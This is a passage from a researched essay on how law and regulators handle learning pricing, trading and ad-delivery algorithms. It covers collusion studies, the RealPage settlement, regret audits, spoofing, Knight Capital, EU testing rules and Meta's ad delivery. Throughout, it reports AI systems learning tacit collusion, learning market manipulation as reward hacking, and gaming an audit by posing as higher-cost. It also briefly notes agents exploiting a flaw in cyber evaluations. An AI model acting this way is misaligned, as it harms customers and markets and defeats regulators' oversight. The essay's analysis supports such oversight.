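Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pairs of pricing programs learn in a simulated market. Each program sets the price for one of two firms that sell similar products, and both firms post their prices simultaneously in each period. When a firm raises its price, some of its customers switch to its rival and others buy nothing. The programs choose among 15 prices, from a little below the competitive price to a little above the monopoly price. When both firms charge the competitive price, neither could earn more in that period by changing only its own price. The monopoly price maximizes their combined profit.

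Each program uses Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with one row for every situation and one column for every price. The situation is the pair of prices posted in the previous period, so the table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The cell Q(s, a) holds an estimate of the long-run profit from posting price a in situation s. After each period the program corrects the one cell it has just used:

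new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × best Q in the next situation]

The learning rate α (0.15 in the main experiment) sets how far new experience overrides old, and δ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. The program posts either the price with the highest estimate in the current row or a random price. Random prices are very frequent at first and become increasingly rare. The programs exchange no messages, and the reward does not include the rival's profit.

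The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. They stopped a session once neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods. They then measured the profit gain:

Δ = (profit reached − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 means full competition, and a gain of 1 means the firms earn as much as a monopolist would. If competitive profit were 100 and monopoly profit 150, a gain of 0.85 would mean a profit of 142.5. The average gain was between 0.70 and 0.90 across all the learning settings tested.

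High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program that learns badly can also get stuck charging them. So the researchers let the programs settle and then forced one to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period. In sessions where both had settled at 1.78, it dropped its price to about 1.54, a cut of 13 per cent. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, and on average it reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent.

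Economists call this pattern punishment, though it consists only of numbers in two tables. During training, a program that undercut its rival earned more for one period and less for several periods afterwards, so its estimates for undercutting ended up lower than those for keeping prices high. Two control experiments support this explanation. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that neither could respond to a cut, profits fell close to the competitive level. Profits also fell when the programs gave little weight to the future. The average gain shrank as firms were added, from 85 per cent with two firms to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

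### Does the result depend on the set-up?

Economists dispute how widely this result applies. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) reviews two critiques. Arnoud den Boer and his co-authors examined the same Q-learning algorithm and concluded that the simulations do not provide enough evidence that such programs systematically learn collusive strategies. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin showed that outcomes can look collusive because the programs explore too little to properly discover that undercutting is profitable.

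The disagreement matters in practice because better programs would undercut their rivals and correct the market if high prices come from poor learning, but would make the problem worse if high prices come from good learning. Calvano and colleagues have decent evidence for the second reading, since a program that was not playing its best response to its rival usually gave up less than 0.5 per cent of its possible profit. But in the main experiment both programs played an exact best response in only about half of the sessions. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, a later reply to another group of critics, Calvano and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the programs explore, and maintain that programs which explore at random learn genuine collusion. They thus defend the original finding but also concede that a design choice matters a great deal.

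The evidence is weaker on speed. With mid-range settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. That would take about 19 months if they changed prices every minute, and more than 2,300 years if they changed prices daily. Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale remains an open issue, although prices start to rise long before the programs settle.

### German petrol stations

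Field data come from real markets rather than artificial ones, but they do not show what the software is doing. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Because they did not know which stations had bought it, they inferred adoption from sudden, lasting changes in a station's pricing behaviour. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software spread.

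A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because stations that buy the software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station that expects a good year might both buy the software and raise its margin. The researchers therefore used decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict whether a station would adopt the software, since those decisions depend less on conditions at any one station. They also compared stations with local competitors to stations without any. If the software raised margins simply by pricing better, a local monopolist's margin should rise too.

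In a 2020 working paper, Assad and others found that adopting pricing algorithms raised petrol stations' margins by 9 per cent in markets with more than one station, but not in monopoly markets. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted an algorithm and rose by 28 per cent if both did. On an illustrative margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28 per cent rise would be a little over 2 cents.

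This pattern is what one would expect if the programs had learned to stop competing, and better demand forecasting does not easily explain it. Still, the adoption dates are estimates, and the data do not show how the software worked. Two stations that bought from the same supplier might have had similar prices for reasons unrelated to learning. The researchers knew of no direct evidence that any software firm or petrol brand had behaved anticompetitively.

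### Language models as price setters

Language models weaken the objection that algorithms take too long to learn to keep prices high, because they are already trained when deployed. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language models setting prices in simulated markets quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, without instructions to collude. Small changes in the wording of the instructions, even innocuous-looking ones, substantially affected how high prices went. The models' reasoning included concerns about starting a price war, which partly explained the high prices.

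*Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing such agents, describes two later experiments that vary the market. In the first, from 2024, firms run by language models sold several goods and chose how much of each to supply. They divided the market by specialising, even though they could not communicate directly. In the second, from 2026, a sales platform and its sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. Nobody has yet shown any of this in a real market.

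The sensitivity to prompt wording is the more useful finding for a court, because a firm writes its own prompt and an investigator can read it. A prompt that told the model to avoid price wars at all costs would be hard for the firm to explain, but instructing its own software is still not an agreement with a competitor.

### The missing agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American cartel law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts distinguish these agreements from tacit collusion, in which a few firms keep prices high because each expects the others to respond to a cut. In the 1930s and 1940s the Supreme Court sometimes found illegal collusion without explicit communication, but in Brooke Group (1993) it said that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful. A claimant who shows parallel prices also needs other evidence that tends to exclude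 independent action.

Hartline and colleagues quote Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, on the reason. He did not think such pricing was desirable, but he found it "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy", because a court would have to order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when setting prices.

European law reaches somewhat further. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers concerted practices as well as agreements, so firms can break the law by knowingly replacing the risks of competition with practical cooperation. In Eturas (2016), the operator of an online booking system told travel agencies that it was capping their discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court could presume that agencies which knew of the message and did not distance themselves had taken part. That case involved a message, however,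 and the Court has long accepted that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do. Parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if coordination is the only plausible explanation.

Two firms that each run a separate Q-learning program on public prices have not sent each other messages or made any promises. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm cannot escape liability for illegal pricing by blaming its algorithm, but that rule does not settle whether the pricing was illegal. Customers are no better off with an ordinary claim, because a seller without a dominant position is generally free to charge what it likes, and negligence law does not usually compensate people for paying too much.

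### RealPage

The largest American case on pricing software involved much more than parallel learning. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued in August 2024, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential data and align their rents. It also alleged that the software had features that limited rent decreases, and that RealPage hosted meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information. A court could therefore look for evidence of an agreement in the contracts, the data sharing and the meetings.

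A North Carolina judge approved a settlement of the federal case in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage must stop using competitors' non-public data when its software calculates rents. It may still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old, but it may not model local effects for any area smaller than a state. It must also remove or redesign the features that limited price cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement requires no admission of wrongdoing. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* adds that North Carolina was continuing its own case. The settlement lasts seven years, which the Justice Department may cut to four, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure*.

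Renters brought their own class actions against RealPage and dozens of landlords. Monterose (2026), in *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*, reports that a Tennessee judge gave final approval to the settlements in October. The class covers people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. According to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the defendants deny wrongdoing and the court has not decided who is right. Later claimants therefore have no ruling from this case on whether following the same software's advice amounts to an agreement.

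These terms are rule-based oversight. They list forbidden inputs and features but set no target for rents. A critic quoted by Common Dreams in *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* (2025) overstated the deal's effect by saying it "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy", since the settlement binds RealPage and makes nothing legal for anyone else. It is fair, though, to make the narrower complaint that a rule about which data a program may use does nothing about a program that learns from rents anyone can look up.

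### California's and New York's statutes

California amended its antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The bill, *AB 325*, makes it unlawful to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a contract, combination or conspiracy to restrain trade. It also forbids coercing another person into adopting a price that such an algorithm recommends. *Algorithmic accountability*, by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, quotes the bill's definition of the term, which covers methods that two or more persons use and that rely on competitor data to influence a price or another commercial term.

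Consider how this would apply to two petrol stations:

- If each station runs a program of its own, the statute does not apply, because no algorithm is common to both. Paul Weiss' *California restricts use of common pricing algorithms* quotes a statement that firms with their own proprietary pricing tools "remain unaffected".
- If both license the same program and it reads pump prices from public signs, it probably counts as a common pricing algorithm, since the definition does not require confidential data. A claimant would still have to prove a conspiracy, or coercion.

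An earlier draft would have banned algorithms that rely on competitors' non-public data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California clarifies antitrust pleading standard* (2025). Even that draft would have covered neither pair of stations.

The change that helps claimants most is California's lower pleading standard. A complaint there need only allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, whereas federal courts generally require facts that exclude the possibility of independent action. Claimants in California can therefore get far enough into a lawsuit to demand the software's logs before they have to show what the firms agreed.

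New York's statute is narrower than California's general law because it focuses on residential rents (Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, *AB 325 and SB 763*). It targets software that collects rental data from two or more landlords, processes the data and recommends rents. It therefore fits the RealPage model closely, but it would not cover two landlords whose separate programs each tracked the other's advertised rents.

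### An audit of the seller's own prices

Hartline and colleagues propose testing sellers' prices rather than whether the sellers agreed on them. They reason that a competing seller charges roughly the price that earns it the most, given its rivals' current prices. A seller that keeps its price high because a cut would bring retaliation gives up profit in each period, and a regulator can detect this from the seller's own sales data. Under this outcome-based oversight, the regulator does not read the program's code, which for a neural network would explain little anyway.

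The quantity they measure is called calibrated regret. Take every period in which the seller posted a particular price, and ask whether a different price would have earned more in those same periods, with the rivals' prices left as they were. Repeat this for every price the seller used, and average the missed profit over all periods:

R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [ (σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ) ]

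Here pₜ is the price in period t, xₜ(p) is the amount the seller would have sold at price p in that period, c is the seller's cost per unit, T is the number of periods, and σ is a rule that swaps each price for another. If no swap would have raised profit, the regret is zero.

Take an invented shop that sells lamps costing it £10 each. It and its only rival both charge £20.

| Price | Lamps sold per day | Daily profit at a cost of £10 |
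|---|---|---|
| £20 | 40 | £400 |
| £18 | 55 | £440 |
| £16 | 65 | £390 |

The shop would have earned £40 a day more by charging £18 while its rival stayed at £20, so its regret is £40 a day. The shop may have stayed at £20 because its rival would have matched the cut, but this does not reduce its regret, because the audit calculates regret with the rival's price held fixed.

The regulator does not know what the lamps cost, so it sets a range of believable costs and uses whichever cost in that range makes the shop look best. At a cost of c, the switch from £20 to £18 would gain 190 − 15c pounds a day, so a higher assumed cost means a smaller regret. Suppose the regulator's target is £10 a day. Under the proposal, a seller passes if its estimated regret plus a margin of error is no more than twice the target, here £20. Leaving the margin aside for now:

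| Highest cost the regulator finds believable | Smallest possible regret per day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | £40 | Fail |
| £11 | £25 | Fail |
| £12 | £10 | Pass |
| £13 | £0 | Pass |

The shop can estimate its sales at £18 only if it sometimes charges £18. The audit therefore requires the shop to choose its prices partly at random and to log, for each period, the probability it gave to each price, the price it posted, and the amount it sold. If the shop charges £18 on one day in ten, chosen at random, and sells 55 lamps that day, the regulator divides 55 by 0.1 and counts 550 for that day and nothing for the other nine. The average over the ten days is 55, which matches the shop's daily sales at £18.

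The test examines each price separately, so the profit a seller makes from private information cannot mask a price that is too high. In the paper's example, one seller can recognise customers who value the product little. It charges them a low price and charges everyone else the same high price as its rival. No single price for all customers would have earned it more, so it would pass a test that checked only for that. It fails this test because a slightly lower price for the other customers would have raised its profit. Sellers' prices can still move together if each seller is responding to demand, as when hotels all charge more on busy weekdays.

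The proposal tells a firm to price without regard to its rivals' reactions, which is close to the order Breyer thought a court could not give. Hartline and colleagues can answer that algorithms meeting the standard already exist, and that a firm can adopt one whatever its rivals do. But the standard is stricter for software than for people, since a shopkeeper may lawfully keep her price unchanged because she expects her rival to match a cut.

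The easiest way around the test is to appear to have higher costs. The lamp shop, whose true cost is £10, passes as soon as the regulator believes that its cost could be £12. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) acknowledges that algorithms can pass this way. The 2024 paper accepts this because regulators of human cartels cannot see into sellers' minds either. That comparison is less reassuring for a program rewarded for profit and penalised for failing the audit, because those incentives push it towards the highest cost it can imitate, even if nobody told it to do so.

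The amount of data needed may be the bigger obstacle. If a seller has five possible prices, scaled so that the highest is 1, and gives each at least a 5 per cent chance in every period, the paper's formula requires about 61 million periods to bring the margin of error down to 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. The seller would also have to set its price at random a quarter of the time. If it did so only 2.5 per cent of the time, it would need about 5.6 billion periods. Even a margin of 0.05 is too coarse for the paper's example of two colluding sellers, where the first could gain at most about 0.006 per period by undercutting. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, so less data might be enough in practice, and the 2025 version no longer requires a seller to give every price some chance. But a petrol station that changes its price a few times a day could not collect enough data for the original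 test.

The test also assumes that a seller's costs never change, which is wrong for petrol. It cannot distinguish collusion from incompetence, because a shop that priced its lamps too low would have regret too. Hartline and colleagues treat a program that has regret as a bad one that its owner should replace, which is reasonable for software but would be a strange reason to fine a seller.

Some of these difficulties are smaller when a platform supplies the pricing tool itself, as Airbnb and eBay could for their sellers. Hartline and colleagues suggest that if sellers have to enter their costs into the tool, the regulator could test their prices against those figures. The lamp shop would then have to record a false cost to pass the test, which existing law can punish.

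## Trading algorithms and the European duty to test for unintended behaviour

A trading program can break the law against market manipulation on its own, because other traders read its orders for hints about where the price is heading. If it learns which orders push the price in its favour, it may manipulate the market even though its owner only told it to make money. By contrast, a pricing program that learns to keep a shop's prices high doesn't break cartel law unless its owner has agreed something with a competitor.

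### How a program could learn to mislead

An exchange publishes an order book, a running list of the prices at which traders offer to buy and sell. Suppose a trader wants to buy 1,000 shares and the lowest asking price is £10.00. She places an order to sell 50,000 shares at £10.02. Other traders, many of them programs, take this as a sign that the price is about to fall and cut their asking prices to £9.97. She buys her 1,000 shares, saving £30, and cancels the large order before anyone accepts it. This is spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand.

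A program could learn the same trick by trial and error. Suppose it earns more reward when it pays less for shares, and can place and cancel orders for free. It will sometimes buy while it has a large sell order standing, and on those occasions it will pay slightly less. Its estimate of the reward for that combination rises, so it uses the combination more often. It needs no concept of deception, or even of other traders. The proxy reward captures the owner's goal of buying shares cheaply and omits only the legal limits on how to do so.

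### Manipulation in simulated markets

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used reinforcement learning to model spoofing and a related tactic called pinging. The program was given these tactics and only had to learn when they were profitable, given trading costs, penalties and how easy it was to trade. In a 2020 experiment by Mizuta, a search procedure found a "pump and dump" by itself. It bought to push the price up and then sold to the trend-following traders who had joined in.

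Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether a program could find such a strategy without any knowledge of how the market works. In their simulated market, each trade permanently moves the price by

θ × (size of the trade)^δ

upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale, and random noise moves it as well. They set δ to 0.1, so a trade a hundred times larger moves the price only about 1.6 times as far. A trader can exploit this by buying in small pieces and selling in large ones.

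Suppose every trade moves a share's price by one penny, whatever the trade's size. Starting at £100, a program buys ten shares one at a time, paying £100.00 for the first, £100.09 for the tenth and £1,000.45 in total. This raises the price to £100.10. The program then sells all ten in a single trade at that price for £1,001.00, making 55 pence without knowing anything about the company. In the study, trading costs grow with the square of each trade's size, which limits how far the program can scale up the trick.

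The program could trade over 21 steps and had to start and finish with no shares. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a method that was given the formula and only had to estimate its parameters from the same amount of data. When the noise was weak, the method with the formula did better. At intermediate noise levels, the learning program found profitable manipulation even with little training data and outperformed the other method. When the noise was strong, neither found any.

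The paper gives good evidence that a program can discover manipulation, but weaker evidence that one would do so in real trading. The program had to finish with no shares, so it could make money only by moving the price, whereas a real trading system can also earn money honestly by predicting prices. The other traders were represented by a formula, so they could not notice the pattern and adapt. The paper also uses "price manipulation" in the economist's sense, meaning any round trip of buying and selling that is expected to profit purely through its own effect on the price. A court might not consider that unlawful.

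According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein shows how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising.

### Profiting from a crisis

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that an autonomous model might learn that some traders earn most when markets are in turmoil, and then act to make turmoil more likely. It might also learn to exploit weaknesses in other firms' trading strategies in ways that trigger or amplify price swings. The Bank added that collusion and other manipulation could emerge without the human manager's intention or awareness, partly because such models are hard to explain.

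Nobody had yet observed what the warning described. In the same document, the Bank reported that autonomous trading models did not yet appear to be widely deployed. Trading firms that used neural networks mostly built them into rule-based systems with a person in the loop. Many markets have too little good data to train an autonomous trader, and a network can behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those it was trained on. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, 55 per cent of the reported uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous.

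### Intent in America, effects in Europe

Under American law, whether trading counts as manipulation depends mostly on the trader's intent. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forbids a series of trades that moves a share's price if the trader's purpose was to induce others to buy or sell. For futures markets, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which enforces that provision, interprets it to require more than recklessness.

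In 2015, a jury convicted Michael Coscia in the first American criminal trial for spoofing. He had used programs to place and cancel his orders, and the programmer who wrote them testified that Coscia had wanted orders that would act as decoys. If Coscia had instead bought a learning program and told it to make a profit, the programmer could not have given that testimony. American courts generally accept recklessness as sufficient for liability under the main securities-fraud rule, so a firm that saw its program spoofing and left it running could still be liable. A firm that never noticed probably would not be, just as a developer whose agents unexpectedly access someone else's server is probably not liable under computer-crime law.

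The EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 defines manipulation by its effect, so nobody has to prove that the trader meant to mislead. Under Article 12, a person manipulates the market by placing an order that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or that holds a price at an artificial level. The article expressly mentions algorithmic strategies. National law must set the maximum fine for firms at no less than €15 million or 15 per cent of annual turnover.

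Purpose matters again in the defence, which requires a firm to show that it had legitimate reasons for the order and followed a market practice that the regulator has accepted. If the firm's program learned to place the order on its own, the firm may struggle to name any reason except that the order earned reward. The lack of a human decision may therefore hurt the firm in a European case, although it helps in an American spoofing case.

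Europe's approach also risks punishing ordinary trading. Market makers, which continuously offer to buy and sell, cancel most of their orders as prices move, and almost any cancelled order can look misleading afterwards. The Market Abuse Regulation lists warning signs, such as orders that change the best displayed price and are withdrawn before execution, but regulators still have to judge each case. A companion directive requires member states to criminalise manipulation only when it is serious and intentional, so European prosecutors may have the same difficulty proving intent as American ones.

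### Knight Capital

A regulator can avoid arguing about intent by charging a firm with having inadequate controls. The market-access rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. A broker must review those controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

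The first firm the SEC punished under the rule was Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that Knight's order router, a program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges, still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg.

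When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began filling customers' orders and kept trading after they were filled. In 45 minutes it turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

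Nobody at Knight intended any of this, but the SEC did not have to prove intent because it could point to missing controls. Knight did not compare the orders entering its router with those leaving it, and it did not require a second technician to check new code. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, and nobody acted on them. The SEC (2013) also faulted Knight for reacting too narrowly to earlier incidents without considering their root causes. A regulator with a similar rule for AI testing could have made the same criticism of OpenAI, which blocked one flaw that its agents had exploited and resumed its cyber evaluations within days.

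Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

Knight's router was ordinary software that followed its instructions and learned nothing, so the case is a poor guide to reward hacking in one important respect. The mistake cost Knight a fortune, so the firm had every reason to notice and fix it, and a limit on losses would have stopped the router early. A program that has learned to manipulate prices makes money for its owner while others bear the loss, so it never triggers a limit on losses, and the trading desk sees a profit.

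The rule might still apply to such a program, since it also requires controls reasonably designed to ensure compliance with all regulatory requirements, including the bans on manipulation. The SEC would then have to show that a reasonable firm would have had controls that could catch the behaviour. This should be fairly easy for a well-known pattern such as spoofing, but much harder for a strategy nobody had seen before.

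### The European testing duty

European law asks firms to look for the unexpected before they trade. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which has applied since January 2018, requires investment firms to test their trading algorithms by methods which ensure that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". The methods must also ensure that the algorithm follows the rules of the trading venue and does not contribute to disorderly trading. Around this duty the Commission set a series of others:

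| Stage | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Before use | Test in an environment separate from live trading; have someone whom senior management has chosen approve the launch; set limits on prices, order sizes, positions and the number of venues |
| As each order goes out | Block orders outside set price ranges and above set sizes; disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a person switches it back on |
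| During trading | Have both the trader and an independent risk function watch in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| In an emergency | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| By the next trading day | Run automated surveillance for signs of manipulation and raise alerts |
| Every year | Assess and validate its own systems; stress-test them at twice the highest volumes of the past six months; have senior management approve the report |

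Most of these duties are management-based oversight. The firm chooses its own limits and test methods and writes its own annual report, which is checked by its internal auditors if it has any. Supervisors can ask for the documents. A few duties, such as the ability to cancel all orders, are closer to fixed rules and work whether or not anyone foresaw the problem. However, cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades, and it does little against spoofing because spoofers already intend to cancel their orders.

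In 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, and national supervisors reviewed the controls that firms must have for blocking orders, following a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but that their practices often differed and were not always robust.

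### Applying the duty to a program that learns

The European Commission did not define "unintended". A sensible reading would cover behaviour that the firm would not have approved had it understood what the program was doing and known the law. If the word meant "not specified in advance", every useful learning program would fail, because firms buy such programs to find strategies that nobody has specified, and if it meant "unwelcome to the firm", a program that had learned a profitable form of spoofing might pass. Whether the firm would have approved can be judged only once someone has worked out what the program is doing. ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, while the Bank of England lists the difficulty of interpreting neural networks among the obstacles to using them for autonomous trading.

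Choosing the test scenarios is harder still. A firm can easily test a program by replaying last year's market data, but the traders in a recording do not react to new orders. A large fake sell order therefore earns nothing in the test, and a program that would spoof in a live market may look harmless. To detect spoofing, the firm needs simulated traders who can be misled, and the result then depends on how realistic they are. The Commission's prescribed stress test does not help, because it checks whether the systems can cope with twice the highest volumes of the previous six months, not how the program treats other traders.

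Firms must test an algorithm again after a substantial change. ESMA counts any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance as a material change, and suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component. Under a strict reading, a firm whose program retrains every night would need a full test and a named person's approval every day.

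ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests its trading program only when a single update raises the share of orders the program cancels by more than five percentage points. That share starts at 60 per cent and rises by half a point each night. After 60 nights the program cancels 90 per cent of its orders, but no update has triggered a test. Comparing each version with the last one tested, instead of with the previous night's, would trigger a test on the eleventh night. ESMA does not prescribe this kind of comparison and leaves firms to manage the risk.

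The testing rules cover algorithms that lead to order execution, but not those that only give advice and leave people to place the orders by hand. A program could therefore learn that a string of small purchases followed by one large sale is profitable and recommend it to a trader, who would place the orders himself. The firm would have no duty to test the program, although the trader might question the recommendation.

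Fixed limits are more reliable because they cap what a program can do without anyone having to guess what it has learned. A maximum of 5,000 shares per order would block the 50,000-share decoy in the spoofing example. Ten orders of 5,000 would still get through, so ESMA wants firms to check the total as well as each order. That check works when a system splits one large order, but it works less well when a program decides on each order separately, because there is no original total to check against.

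### Regulators in 2025 and 2026

ESMA (2026) issued its briefing in February as a non-binding aid to national supervisors, and neither it nor the 2017 regulation creates a specific duty for learning systems. In the briefing, ESMA asks supervisors to check how firms account for AI in their annual self-assessments. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Macfarlanes, adds that ESMA expects firms to consider the particular risks of signals from reinforcement learning and generative AI when they set the limits that block orders. The EU's AI Act does not class AI-based trading as high-risk, so most of the Act's stricter obligations do not apply to it. ESMA notes that the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

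British regulators have mostly issued warnings and gathered information. The Bank of England said in 2025 that it would monitor the use of AI, and it listed reports of AI incidents among the information it might collect later. After Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended AI-specific stress tests, the Bank replied in a letter published in April 2026 that it was analysing scenarios for AI's effects on the economy and financial markets (reported in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*). Nikhil Rathi, head of the Financial Conduct Authority, which polices market abuse, said in October that the pace of change in AI had magnified the risks of volatility and market abuse, according to Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026).

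Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). These dangers arise largely from how programs respond to one another. European law allows a firm to test its algorithm alone, but an algorithm could pass every such test and still contribute to these dangers. A useful stress test would therefore have to run many firms' programs in the same simulated market.

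## Meta's advertisement delivery and a settlement that measures outcomes

European market law judges a misleading order mainly by its effect, and American civil rights law has a comparable rule for housing and jobs. The Justice Department relied on that rule in a case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta's software showed housing advertisements unevenly to men and women and to people of different races, although the advertisers had not asked for this. The 2022 settlement let Meta choose the remedy but set numerical targets for the result, making it one of the few examples of outcome-based oversight of a learning system.

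### How an audience becomes uneven

Advertisers on Facebook choose who is eligible to see an ad, for example every adult in one city. Facebook then decides which of those people actually see it. Whenever a user opens a page with room for an ad, Facebook runs an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that user and shows the one with the highest total value. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

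total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Facebook usually also sets the bid, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose a timber company will pay $1 per click for a job ad, and Facebook predicts that 2 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women would click. Ignoring the quality score, the ad is worth 2 cents in an auction to reach a man and 1 cent in one to reach a woman. If the best rival ad is worth 1.5 cents in both, the job ad wins every auction for a man and none for a woman. In an audience with equal numbers of men and women, a third of the people who would have clicked are women, but none of them sees the ad.

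Prices can have the same effect when the predictions are equal. Suppose 2 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women would click the job ad, but other advertisers compete harder for women, so the best rival ad is worth 1.5 cents for a man and 3 cents for a woman. The job ad again reaches only men. Real auctions vary from user to user, so their audiences are less lopsided.

Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found the price effect in *Algorithmic bias?* (2019), a field test of an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They ran the ad in 191 countries and targeted men and women equally, but about 20 per cent more men than women saw it. Women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it, so lack of interest could not explain the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that the system favoured men because it tried to keep costs down, and younger women cost more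 to reach because other advertisers value them highly.

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested that explanation and looked for others, spending over $8,500 on hundreds of ads. They ran one ad for the same audience at daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55 per cent of the people reached at very low budgets and under 45 per cent at high ones, as one would expect if ads with small budgets lose the auctions to reach women.

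Further tests varied the ads' content while keeping the targeting identical. A bodybuilding ad could reach an audience that was over 80 per cent men, and a cosmetics ad one that was over 90 per cent women. Ads about hip-hop could reach an audience that was over 85 per cent Black, and ads about country music one that was over 80 per cent white.

Users might have caused these gaps if men clicked on the bodybuilding ad in its first hours and Facebook then looked for more people like them. To check, Ali and colleagues made the pictures more than 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw a blank white square while the file still contained the image. Delivery still differed according to the hidden picture. Since viewers couldn't have reacted to it, Facebook's software had probably classified the image and predicted who would be interested.

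Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers inferred it from location. They uploaded lists of white voters from one set of areas and Black voters from another, using North Carolina's public voter records, then counted deliveries by area. At the extremes, their ads for timber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white, while the audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85 per cent female and the audience for taxi company ads was 75 per cent Black. The housing ads also shared the same targeting and budget, but their audiences ranged from about 51 to over 72 per cent Black.

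Ali and colleagues caution that these figures describe only their own ads and don't show how housing or job ads are delivered in general. But they ran the ads at the same time with the same audience and budget, so the differences must have come from delivery.

Whether this was reward hacking depends on whose goal the clicks are meant to measure. The timber company wants good applicants and uses clicks as a proxy, so it loses when the system doesn't show the ad to women who would have applied. Facebook loses nothing, because it sells the same space to another advertiser. The women lose the most, and no one's metric counts their loss.

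### Liability without intent

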